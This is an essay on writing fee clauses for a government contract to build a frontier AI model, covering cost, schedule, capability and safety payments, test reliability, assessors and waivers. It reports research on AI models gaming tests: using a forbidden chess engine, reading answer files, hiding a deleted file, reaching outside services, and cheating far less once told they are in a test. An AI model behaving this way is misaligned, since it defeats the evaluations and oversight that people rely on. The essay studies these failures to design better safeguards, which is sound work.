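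Before signing, the project should also record why it chose each amount. A $200m forfeiture is easy to defend for a fault that could plausibly cause billions of dollars in damage, but it would look like punishment if the lab had only filed a test report late. Edwards covers only American law, so an international project would have to settle which country's law governs the contract and check that country's rule on penalties before setting the amounts.

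## Choosing capability and safety measures that can carry a fee

A minimum safety score of 80 protects the project only if evaluators can tell an 80 from a 60. Researchers designed most tests of AI models to compare models or warn of dangers, when nobody stood to lose $200m over the result. Some of these tests will become unreliable once a lab's fee depends on them.

A measure can carry a fee only if both sides fix its definition at signing, the contractor cannot easily manipulate the result, the margin of error is known, and both sides accept the judge. The Wrights' airspeed measure did well on all four, except that the meaning of "average" was unclear. The F-35's readiness rate did badly, partly because officials and Lockheed adjusted it together every quarter.

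### Fixing the definition

The measured rate of cheating can depend on how a test is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine within its reach. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file defining the model's own ability as what it could work out for itself. Astra read the file and used the engine in none of five attempts. A project that based its fee on the rate of cheating would have recorded 100 per cent without the file and zero with it, and the lab could have argued that the original wording allowed the engine.

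The definition also has to cover the software around the model. Endor Labs, a security company, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real security flaws. The share of its fixes that passed tests of whether the code worked was 59.8 per cent with one agent program and 72.6 per cent with another. If each percentage point counted as a point on the invented contract's capability index, the choice of program would change the lab's fee by about $77m.

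Refusals cause similar trouble. Fable 5 handed about 8 per cent of the tasks in one index to an older model, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

Even a respected measure may change during a contract. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR published the measure in March 2025, revised the set of tasks in January 2026 and was using new, harder tasks by November. A contract signed in 2025 that tied a fee to "METR's time horizon" could have meant any of these three versions.

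The contract should therefore name one version of each test, and the project should keep a copy of the tasks and the software. The project should also commission its own measurements. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR may measure a new model some time after its release, or skip it. A lab whose fee depended on METR's published figure could wait months for its money.

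### What a capability score measures

Models can raise their scores by cheating, even if the lab does nothing to encourage them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited 1,518 attempts individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average but solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks honestly. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the testing system's files.

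At $6m a point, that gap of about 15 points would be worth $92m to the lab, which could collect the money just by not looking too hard for cheating. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still got some passes by cheating. So a capability bonus should be payable only after someone outside the lab has read the test records.

The error in a capability score can also be large. METR (2026) timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, about as large as the differences between people, would raise or lower a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3. If a contract paid $20m for each doubling of the horizon, that error would raise or lower the fee by $24m.

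A formula that pays the same for every point also assumes that every point is the same size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, unlike a thermometer, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds from 228 tasks and 26 models that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a lab paid for each doubling would earn the same for both because both are tenfold increases.

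A benchmark also may not resemble the work the project needs done. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is likely because real work is messier than a benchmark task, but a gap that wide suggests that the project should build its index from the jobs it wants the model to do. It could then set a price for the ability to do each job, and would not have to decide what a point is worth.

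### How far a fixed target drifts in 18 months

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's earlier trend from 2019 to 2025. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At the 3.6-month rate, an 18-month contract would cover five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

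| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Where a 27-hour horizon ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.9 times | 160 hours |
| 3.96 months | 23 times | 630 hours |
| 3.6 months | 32 times | 864 hours |
| 3.24 months | 47 times | 1,270 hours |

The rows either side of 3.6 months show the effect of a 10 per cent error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than that in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much better known than the horizon of any one model. But over 18 months, even a 10 per cent error either way means the horizon could be anywhere from 630 to 1,270 hours.

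A buyer who used the older trend would set the target at 160 hours. If the newer trend continued, a lab that only kept pace with the field would beat that target by 2.4 doublings and, at $20m a doubling, collect $49m.

It may not be possible to measure an 864-hour horizon anyway. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of that length would take 86,400 hours, or about 43 person-years, and cost about $26m at $300 an hour.

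Experts who follow the field closely have misjudged its speed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95 per cent interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it may already have passed 24 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original forecast but was measured on different tasks.

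A clearer miss involves FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September, as Todd reported in October in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If the invented contract had set its target at 32 per cent and paid $6m for each percentage point above it, a lab that scored 94 per cent would have earned a bonus of $372m. That is more than twice the target fee, for a score that the project could have bought on the open market, and only six percentage points of possible improvement would have remained to reward.

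The project could allow for expected progress by setting the target on the trend, but the trend itself can change. In METR's assessment, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it, capabilities have recently advanced at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose the capability index had been rising by 10 points a year, so the two sides set the target 15 points above the best current model. A lab that only keeps up with the field then gets these bonuses:

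| Actual pace, compared with the old trend | Points gained in 18 months | Bonus at $6m a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 19.5 | $27m |
| 2 times | 30 | $90m |
| 3 times | 45 | $180m |

The drift also depends on the subject of the test. Epoch AI found that the measures showing a speed-up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A target for, say, judging the quality of a policy report might become outdated much more slowly.

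### Resetting the target or comparing with other labs

If the two sides agreed to reset the capability target halfway through, the lab would gain by hiding progress before the reset. Hiding five points until afterwards would earn it $30m more at the end. The project would also be negotiating with a lab it could no longer easily replace. Both problems shrink if the contract sets the new target by a formula based on other companies' models, because the lab's own results then don't affect the target.

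The American successive-target contract, which resets the target cost once early results are in, does not solve this. The *FAR Overhaul* text requires only cost, profit and price elements, not a technical target. An agency could probably add one, since the same text permits contract types it does not describe if they serve the government's interests and follow the agency's procedures. The new clause would still need protection against a lab that hides its progress.

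A relative target needs no forecast. The project could pay the lab for each point by which its model, on the day of delivery, beats the average of the three best public models from other labs. If those models have gained 30 points and the lab's has gained 32, the lab earns $12m. The lab earns no bonus for progress that all labs share. Lewis's objection is also weaker here, because a test can usually show which of two models is better even when it cannot show by how much.

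The drawback is that a relative target pays the lab to outpace its competitors. If the other labs slowed down for safety and gained only 15 points, the bonus would rise from $12m to $102m. The lab would therefore be reluctant to share a safety technique with other labs, and a project that hired several labs would be paying them to work against one another. The comparison also covers only public models, so the lab might earn the bonus while well behind the models its rivals use internally.

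For these reasons, a capability target looks better as a minimum than as a source of large bonuses. A minimum based on the project's own needs does not become outdated in the same way. If the project needs a model that can check the design of a power station, a model that can do so still meets that need when every other lab's model can do the same, although the project may have overpaid. If the project also wants to offer a bonus, it could use a relative target with a low cap, perhaps $20m.

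### Rates of misbehaviour in standard tests

Safety tests usually count how often a model does something wrong. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public set of them, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each model, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it.

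The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. This wide spread is encouraging, because a test that gave every model nearly the same score would be useless for setting a fee. It is much less clear whether the test can distinguish Astra from the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1 per cent.

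An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheats 4 per cent of the time in all of them. These are different dangers, and the lab could bring the first model's score to zero by fixing its behaviour in that one scenario.

Another test may rank the same models differently. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent on Gray Swan's test. Peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. A lab that knew both results would push hard for the contract to use the test that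 made its model look better.

After signing, the lab would be tempted to train the model on situations like those in the test. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which stops a lab from training on those exact questions but not on similar ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show how little time and computing such training might take. They had AI agents invent ways to improve a model's scores on public safety tests for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and the best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours.

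The model must have been far smaller than a frontier model, so a lab would spend more than that, but the $5m that the invented lab spent on training to the test may still be too high. However, the improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained against, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Some of what a lab does to raise its score will make the model safer, and the project cannot easily tell how much. The project should pay only for results on tests the judge has written since the lab's last chance to train, and compare those results with the lab's score on the published tests.

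### Incident counts, completed procedures and safety arguments

The project could instead count what goes wrong in real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection, lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. Nobody has verified the reports. An AI classifier rated 40.7 per cent of them negligible and 3.4 per cent severe. In a raw count, the many trivial cases would obscure the 121 severe ones, and a model with twice as many users would probably produce twice as many reports.

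The larger difficulty is that a count includes only the incidents someone notices. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built an AI monitor to search its test records for cheating, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Suppose a lab's model misbehaves 100 times and each recorded case costs the lab $1m. If the lab replaced a monitor that catches 40 cases with one that catches 80, it would lose another $40m. A lab paid on incident counts would be tempted to run a poor monitor, limit what it logs and classify serious cases as minor.

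Completed procedures are easier to count. The contract lists the tests and reviews the lab must carry out, as Hong Kong's does for building sites, and an inspector can confirm that each was done. The measurement error is small, and the lab knows exactly what it has to do. But the lab would be tempted to do each item as cheaply as the wording allows, and a completed test may have measured nothing. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service on the open internet. The test was informative only because somebody read the record, and a lab paid for completion could have collected the fee without reading it. Procedures are therefore a better basis for the separate payment for safety work than for a verdict on the finished model.

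A written safety argument is meant to answer the question that matters to the project, which is whether the model is safe enough for a stated use. The lab sets out its reasoning, the evidence for each step, and what would prove it wrong. Reviewers then look for flaws. The lab has to address problems that a score can leave out, such as a model that can detect when it is being tested. The lab would be tempted to write persuasively, leave out experiments that went badly and press for friendly reviewers. The verdict is also a judgement, much like the decision on an award fee, so two competent panels might disagree.

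| Measure | What it does well | What a lab paid on it would be tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of misbehaviour in tests | Gives a number that a second tester can check | Train on similar situations and lobby for an easy test |
| Incident count | Covers real use | Look less hard and play down what it finds |
| Completed procedures | Leaves little room for dispute | Do each item as cheaply as possible |
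| Reviewed safety argument | Covers dangers that no test measures | Leave out bad results and seek friendly reviewers |

The best minimum requirement is probably a reviewed safety argument that must include the results of the judge's own private tests. A lab trying to cheat would then have to both game the tests and mislead the reviewers. Incident counts are better left out of the fee, because the project needs honest reports more than another penalty.

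### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is not true of some recent models. peralice put two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable into an environment with a planted shortcut and measured how often they took it. peralice then told the models, in one line at the start of the instructions, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

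| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about four-fifths less when it learned that it was in a test. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and compared the models in one environment, very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system and no planted trap, and peralice concluded that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. That fits with the model having learned to avoid obvious traps more than to be honest.

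Anthropic's own figures suggest that models often recognise tests. cheema (2026) discusses these figures, from the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model regarded a conversation as a test, then scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the belief influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of audit conversations, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the belief changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

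If a lab trains its model heavily on test-like situations and pays less attention to everything else, the model may learn to tell tests from other situations without being taught to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor.

The project should run each test in several versions, some that look like tests and some that look like ordinary work, and base the fee on the worst result. If the contract required a cheating rate below 10 per cent, Fable 5.2 would pass on a version where it cheated 7 per cent of the time and fail on one where it cheated 34 per cent of the time. The judge could also build tests from records of the lab's real work, which a model should find harder to recognise as tests.

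### What a 10 per cent error does to the fee

Suppose $200m of fee depends on a safety test that wrongly passes 10 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. A lab with a safe model can expect $180m, and a lab with an unsafe one can expect $20m, so the reward for making the model safe is $160m instead of $200m. The two-month test programme, which costs the lab $39m, then pays for itself only if it raises the probability that the model is safe by about 24 percentage points, compared with about 20 points if the safety test were perfect.

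What the project pays, and how far it can trust the verdict, depends on how likely the model was to be safe in the first place:

| Chance that the model is safe before the test | Fee the project expects to pay | Passing models that are unsafe | Failing models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100m | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | $148m | 2.7% | 31% |
| 95% | $172m | 0.6% | 68% |

The bottom row would cause the most arguments. If nearly all labs deliver safe models, two-thirds of the labs that lose $200m will have done nothing wrong. Labs will know this when they bid, so one that was sure its model was safe would want about $222m at stake to expect to earn $200m.

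Running three different tests and going by the majority is better than letting a lab that fails try again. With three tests, a safe model passes 97.2 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 2.8 per cent, which widens the gap between their expected fees from $160m to $189m. This works only if the tests differ enough that they don't share the same errors. If the lab gets a second attempt instead, and the errors in the two attempts are unrelated, a safe model passes 99 per cent of the time, for an expected fee of $198m, and an unsafe model passes 19 per cent of the time, for $38m. The gap stays at $160m, and the project accepts nearly twice as many unsafe models as it would with one attempt. After five attempts, an unsafe model would have a 41 per cent chance of passing.

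A model that recognises tests reduces the reward for safety more than ordinary error does. If this raised the rate of wrongly passed models from 10 to 50 per cent, the reward would fall to $80m, and the test programme would have to raise the probability of a safe model by 49 percentage points to pay for itself.

The 10 per cent figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a frontier model. The project could estimate how often the test is wrong by having a separate team build models with deliberate faults, mix them with ordinary models and give them all to the testers. This would be expensive, but a project can afford it if $200m is about to depend on the test's result.

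### Who judges

Outside assessors gained much better access to the leading labs in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require what it described as narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

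METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how such terms work in practice. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

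That may well be a good reason, and disclosing the gaps is much better than hiding them. But readers of the public report have to take METR's word for its conclusions. A project could not withhold $200m on an assessor's word alone, and a lab could not fairly contest a verdict if only the assessor had seen the evidence.

A project that pays for the model can demand more. The judge should give the project and the lab a full report, and the lab should be able to redact only the public version. The lab can protect its trade secrets by requiring the few people who read the report for the project to sign confidentiality agreements. The contract should set the scope of the judge's access so that the lab cannot narrow it later. Any right to delay publication should have a time limit and should not delay the report to the project, because a late verdict could decide whether the lab earns its $15m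 for delivering a month early.

To keep the judge impartial, the project should pay it the same amount whatever the verdict, and the judge should do no other paid work for the lab. Small testing companies may find the second condition hard to meet, since the leading labs are their natural customers. Gray Swan's list of updates includes results for a model with the same name as the company's own product, Cygnet. That need not bias the results, but a lab that lost money because of the test would certainly bring it up.

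The project also has a stake in the result. It saves $200m if the model fails, but if the project is already late, it may badly want the model to pass. Neither side should therefore choose the assessor alone. They could agree on three or four acceptable assessors before signing and draw one by lot when the model is ready. The losing side could then appeal to another assessor on the list, who would run fresh tests on a stored copy of the same model. The project would pay for a successful appeal, and the lab would pay if it lost, so that an appeal did not become a cheap second attempt.

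## A complete fee clause for a frontier AI contract, tested on different outcomes

The clause below combines cost, speed, capability and safety into one fee for the invented contract. It is meant as an illustration, not as recommended wording.

The target fee is $200m: the original $160m plus the $40m the negotiators had set aside for a safety bonus. The lab earns $120m of this, adjusted for cost, when the project accepts the model. The project holds the other $80m, along with any bonuses for speed and capability, for two years after delivery and pays this money only if the lab meets a safety condition.

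| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Target cost | $2,000m |
| Base fee | $120m, plus or minus 30 cents for each dollar below or above the target cost, up to $240m |
| Late delivery | $15m off the base fee for each month |
| Safety payment | $80m |
| Early-delivery bonus | $15m a month, up to $45m |
| Capability bonus | $6m a point, up to $18m |
| Safety condition | A score of at least 80 at delivery, and no serious fault in the next two years |
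| Safety account | Up to $100m and four months of approved safety work, outside the target cost and the schedule |

The lab's fee comes in two payments:

fee at delivery = $120m + 0.30 × ($2,000m − counted cost) − $15m × months late

fee two years later = $80m + $15m × months early + $6m × points above target, if the lab has met the safety condition

Counted cost is everything the project repays except approved safety work. The fee at delivery can't fall below zero.

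An outside assessor scores the model after reviewing the lab's safety argument and running private tests. The project refuses any model that scores below 80, unless its member governments vote to waive the requirement. American rules tie fees only to targets, so a US agency would have to tie the $80m to a target slightly above the minimum. If the model never reaches 80, the lab earns no fee, but the project still repays the lab's costs. According to the Department of Defense, a cost-reimbursement contract in America requires only the contractor's best efforts.

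The safety account covers agreed tests and the repair of any fault that the lab reports before the assessor finds it. The delivery clock stops during this work. If the assessor finds an unreported fault, the repair is ordinary work, so the lab pays its 30 per cent share and the clock keeps running.

The capability bonus depends on how far the model beats the average of the three best public models from other labs. Those labs keep improving their models while the clock is stopped. If their average index score rises by 20 points a year, it would rise by more than three points during two months of testing, which is enough to eliminate the $18m bonus. The contract should therefore make the comparison date earlier by the length of the stoppage.

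If a serious fault appears within two years of delivery, the lab loses all the held money, or half if it was the first to report the fault. Taking only a quarter from a lab that reports first would encourage more reports, but a lab on target could then knowingly deliver a faulty model, report the fault afterwards and lose only $20m. If it gained $10m outside the contract for each month it saved, skipping a two-month repair would make up the whole loss.

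Held money earns interest, so waiting costs the lab little. The project holds the bonuses as well as the $80m because otherwise it would have to ask for them back if a fault was found.

This is much more than buyers usually hold. The standard American clause, FAR's *52.216-10 Incentive Fee* (2011), limits the reserve to 15 per cent of the fee or $100,000, whichever is less, and the buyer releases most of it once the contractor has filed its final cost records. The European Space Agency (ESA) buys spacecraft for its member governments, and its general contract conditions, ESA (2015), normally require contractors to repair defects for a year. But once ESA has accepted a product, it generally can't claim for damage the product causes unless the contractor was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. An AI project that borrowed ESA's conditions would have to add the two-year holdback.

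### Six outcomes

In the three early outcomes below, the lab spends an extra $100m to deliver a model three months early and three points above the target. Repairing a fault costs $60m and takes two months.

| Outcome | Counted cost | Fee at delivery | Fee two years later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on target | $2,000m | $120m | $80m | $200m |
| Early and safe | $2,100m | $90m | $143m | $233m |
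| Early, but the model scores 72 and the governments accept it under a waiver | $2,100m | $90m | $0 | $90m |
| Late, because the assessor's tests found a fault | $2,060m | $72m | $80m | $152m |
| Late, because the lab reported the same fault itself | $2,000m | $120m | $80m | $200m |
| Early, but a serious fault comes to light 14 months after delivery | $2,100m | $90m | $0 | $90m |

The early lab earns $143m more with a safe model than with one that fails the condition, whether the failure is found before or after delivery. Reporting the fault earns the lab $48m more than leaving it for the assessor to find. Running the two-month test programme, which the lab skipped under the original safety bonus, no longer reduces its fee.

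The $80m also stays the same when the lab overruns. A lab that has spent $2,400m has no base fee left, but it can still lose the safety payment.

### Where less safety still pays

None of the unsafe outcomes in the table pays more than its safe counterpart, but the table leaves out three cases in which the lab can still gain from being less safe.

The most serious case is a fault that the lab knows about and expects the assessor to miss. The lab loses no fee by reporting it, but the repair delays the model by two months, so a lab that gains $10m a month elsewhere loses $20m. A lab that is otherwise on target has $80m to lose if the fault is discovered within two years, so it does better on average by hiding the fault if the chance of that is below 25 per cent (20 ÷ 80). For the early lab, which has $143m to lose, the threshold is 14 per cent. If the fault first appears in the third year,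 the lab keeps its whole fee.

A lab can also gain by being careless early on. Suppose it skips $20m of checks during training and finishes a month sooner. Its base fee rises by $6m and it becomes eligible for a $15m speed bonus. When a fault turns up, the lab reports it, the project pays $60m for the repair and the clock stops. The delivered model may be just as safe, but the lab is $21m better off. Charging the lab 30 per cent of the repair would recover $18m of that but give it a reason to hide faults. A better remedy is to put as many of these checks as possible on the list of paid safety work. Skipping them would then earn the lab no extra fee and, since the clock stops for listed work, save it no time. The $100m limit on the safety account at least caps the project's loss.

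In the remaining case, the assessor finds a large fault. If the repair costs $30m a month, each month takes $24m off the lab's fee ($9m for its share of the cost and $15m for the delay). A repair that takes longer than about three and a third months therefore loses the lab more than the $80m it would give up under a waiver. A lab that is otherwise on target and faces a four-month repair would earn $104m by making the repair, but $120m if the governments accepted the model as it was. The lab can't grant itself a waiver, but it can work slowly and tell every government how badly the model is needed while it waits for one.

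### Who can waive the safety condition

Officials who are responsible for the delivery date should have no power to waive the condition. In a project with 12 member governments, the specimen rule excludes the lab's home government from the vote and requires at least eight of the other 11 to vote for the waiver, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The governments can vote only after they have had the assessor's full report for 14 days. Each waiver names the uses it allows and ends after six months unless the governments vote to renew it.

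A simple majority for a waiver would be too easy to reach once most of the governments had waited months for the model. Unanimity would let one government block a sensible waiver, perhaps to help a lab of its own. Each government has one vote, however much it contributes, because the danger from a faulty model does not depend on who paid for it.

A waiver lets the project use the model but doesn't restore the lab's held fee. The same majority must approve any change to the required score, the tests or the list of assessors. Otherwise officials could avoid a vote by amending the contract to require a score of 70 instead of 80.

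The US Department of Energy (DOE) has a less demanding safeguard of this kind for contractors that handle nuclear hazards or classified information. Under DOE's *Part 942* (2026), a contracting officer needs a senior official's agreement before cutting a fee for a safety failure, or before deciding not to cut it when the failure would otherwise justify a cut. Most approval rules cover only the decision to cut, which makes leniency the easier choice.

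DOE cuts more of the fee for worse failures. The worst, such as one that could reasonably be expected to kill a worker, cost 26 to 100 per cent of the fee for a six- or 12-month period. The mildest cost no more than 11 per cent. The officer must consider mitigating factors, such as whether the contractor identified the problem itself. If the invented project spread its $200m evenly over three six-month periods, one of the worst failures would cost the lab between about $17m and $67m before any reduction for mitigating factors. The lower figure is less than the $20m the lab could gain by saving two months.

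At least one contract for ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, has used a looser rule that lets the ITER Organization reduce payments "in proportion to the scale of the failure". This can cover unforeseen failures, but the contractor can't work out in advance what a failure would cost it. A stated $80m is probably more persuasive to a lab deciding whether to run another test.

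### Unearned fees and changes to the work

Fee that the lab fails to earn goes back to the member governments. The project may not redirect it to a new bonus, a later target or other work by the same lab. The F-35 programme redirected more than $100m of unearned fee in this way. The project can buy better test equipment from its ordinary budget. Because unearned fee goes back to the governments, the project's office cannot increase its budget by failing a model.

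The targets have to change when the project changes the work. Suppose it asks for a new capability that adds $200m and three months. If the targets stayed the same, the lab would lose $60m for the extra cost and $45m for the delay. The project should add $200m to the target cost and three months to the schedule, and raise the base fee by $12m to keep it at 6 per cent of the target cost. The FAR clause likewise provides for a signed agreement to adjust the target cost and the target, minimum and maximum fees as appropriate. If the change makes the model more capable, the project should also add tests to the safety list.

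The lab in the invented contract has more bargaining power over a change than it had over the original contract, because no other lab can easily take over. It could use this power to pad the target cost. Fusion for Energy (F4E), the agency that manages Europe's contribution to ITER, was a buyer in a similar position when ITER's requirements changed. In a 2025 notice, F4E said it had kept its existing contractor because a new one would have duplicated work and caused delays.

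ESA decides who pays for a change by what caused it. ESA pays if it changed its own requirements or failed to do what it promised. The contractor pays for every other change and bears any effect on the schedule. ESA normally requires a binding quotation before it agrees to a change, but in urgent cases it can order the work to start under a spending limit while the contractor prepares one. An AI project could do the same and leave the new work out of the counted cost until the two sides agree on a price, so that the lab would gain no fee by delaying that agreement.

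If the project causes a delay, the delivery date moves by the same amount and the cost of waiting is left out of the counted cost. The FAR clause also leaves out the cost of delays that neither the contractor nor its subcontractors could control. ESA's contractors have a month to report anything likely to cause a delay. On an 18-month AI contract, a week would be better, because with earlier notice the project may still be able to fix the problem.

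The lab should not be able to negotiate an extension after missing the date. According to ESA's *Other aspects and related questions*, an extension is valid only if the agency's named representatives agree to it in a formal written amendment before the current date passes.

ESA charges for delay by the day. Under its standard scale, the contractor on a $2,000m fixed-price research contract would pay about $18m a month for the first 60 days and $60m a month after that, if the charge applied to the whole price. The charge would stop growing after 142 days, when it reached the limit of 10 per cent, or $200m. Under the specimen clause, a lab on target for cost would keep losing fee for eight months.

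Costs also need a limit, because above $2,400m the lab could spend more to earn a speed bonus and the project would pay all of the extra cost. ESA's cost-reimbursement contracts set a limit beyond which the agency need not pay unless it agrees in writing. The contractor must warn ESA when the next 60 days' commitments would take the total past 75 per cent of that limit. With a $2,400m limit, the lab would have to give this warning before it reached $1,800m, while the project still had time to change its plans.

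### Settling a disputed test result

Test disputes should be settled quickly because each month is worth $15m to the lab. ESA sends contract disputes to a board of two senior people from each side and ESA's own industrial ombudsman. The board has two months to decide, and its decision stands unless one side objects within ten working days of receiving it. If one side does object, the dispute can go to arbitration. The contractor must keep working in the meantime.

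Formal cases seem to be rare. ESA's *Ombuds FAQs* reports about ten informal requests for help a year and one formal request about every three years, often over late payments or intellectual property. F4E's *Model direct supply contract* also has an annex on mediation. But these bodies mostly deal with disputes over money and rights, which can wait longer than a disagreement about whether a finished model is safe. A lab might also doubt that a board with three of its five members from the project's side would be neutral.

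Under the specimen clause, either side has five working days to challenge a result. Two more assessors from the agreed list then test a stored copy of the model at the same time, and the majority of the three results decides. The assessors have 21 days, so the contract should use tests that a new team can repeat in that time. If the lab appeals, the 21 days count towards the delivery date if it loses but not if it wins. Losing therefore costs the lab about $10m, which discourages hopeless appeals.

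Using two new assessors is safer than letting one overrule the original result. Suppose each assessor wrongly passes 10 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones, their errors are unrelated, and every lab that fails appeals.

| Appeal rule | Safe models accepted | Unsafe models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 90% | 10% |
| One new assessor can overrule the first | 99% | 19% |
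| Two new assessors must both pass the model | 98.1% | 10.9% |

With two new assessors, about four-fifths of the safe models that first failed get through, and very few of the unsafe ones do.

If the project challenges a pass, it also needs both new assessors to agree with it, and it pays for the tests if it loses. Disputes about what the contract means or how much one side owes can go to ordinary arbitration. Arbitrators may award money but may not order the project to accept a model that failed. The project must not deploy the model while a safety result is in dispute.

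### Reaching the people who do the work

Holding the lab's bonus for two years does little good if the lab pays its managers their speed bonuses on delivery day. Suppose the lab promised 100 senior staff a third of its $45m speed bonus, or $150,000 each. If they were paid at delivery, they would keep the money even if a fault later cost the lab all its held fee, and they could have changed jobs by then.

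The specimen clause therefore requires any staff bonus for speed or capability on this contract to carry the same safety condition and two-year wait. Safety testers and their managers may not receive these bonuses. The lab may not cut anyone's pay for reporting a fault, and staff may report directly to the project. The lab must also give everyone on the job a one-page explanation of the fee, because incentives can't influence people who don't know about them.

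The project also needs some control over who does the safety work, since the lab could formally meet its obligations while moving its best testers to another product. Under ESA's conditions, the contract names key staff. The contractor must give notice before replacing one of them and show that the replacement is equally qualified, and ESA has ten days to object. An AI contract could likewise name the head of safety testing and a few senior testers.

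Each subcontractor needs terms that fit its job. A company that supplies office software has no effect on the model's safety, and a small testing company could not survive a large forfeiture. ESA requires subcontracts to protect its rights and to give each subcontractor duties suited to its part of the work. ESA can also inspect subcontractors' premises on five days' notice. The main contractor remains responsible for the subcontractors' work, so a lab could not keep its safety payment by blaming a supplier for a fault.

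If the lab hires a subcontractor to attack the model for a fixed $5m, the subcontractor keeps whatever it saves by stopping early. Paying for each completed and recorded attack would be better. The *FAR Overhaul* text extends the ban on percentage-of-cost fees to subcontracts, unless the main contract has a firm fixed price. A subcontractor whose work affects safety, such as one that prepares training data, could have part of its fee held for two years on the same condition as the lab's.

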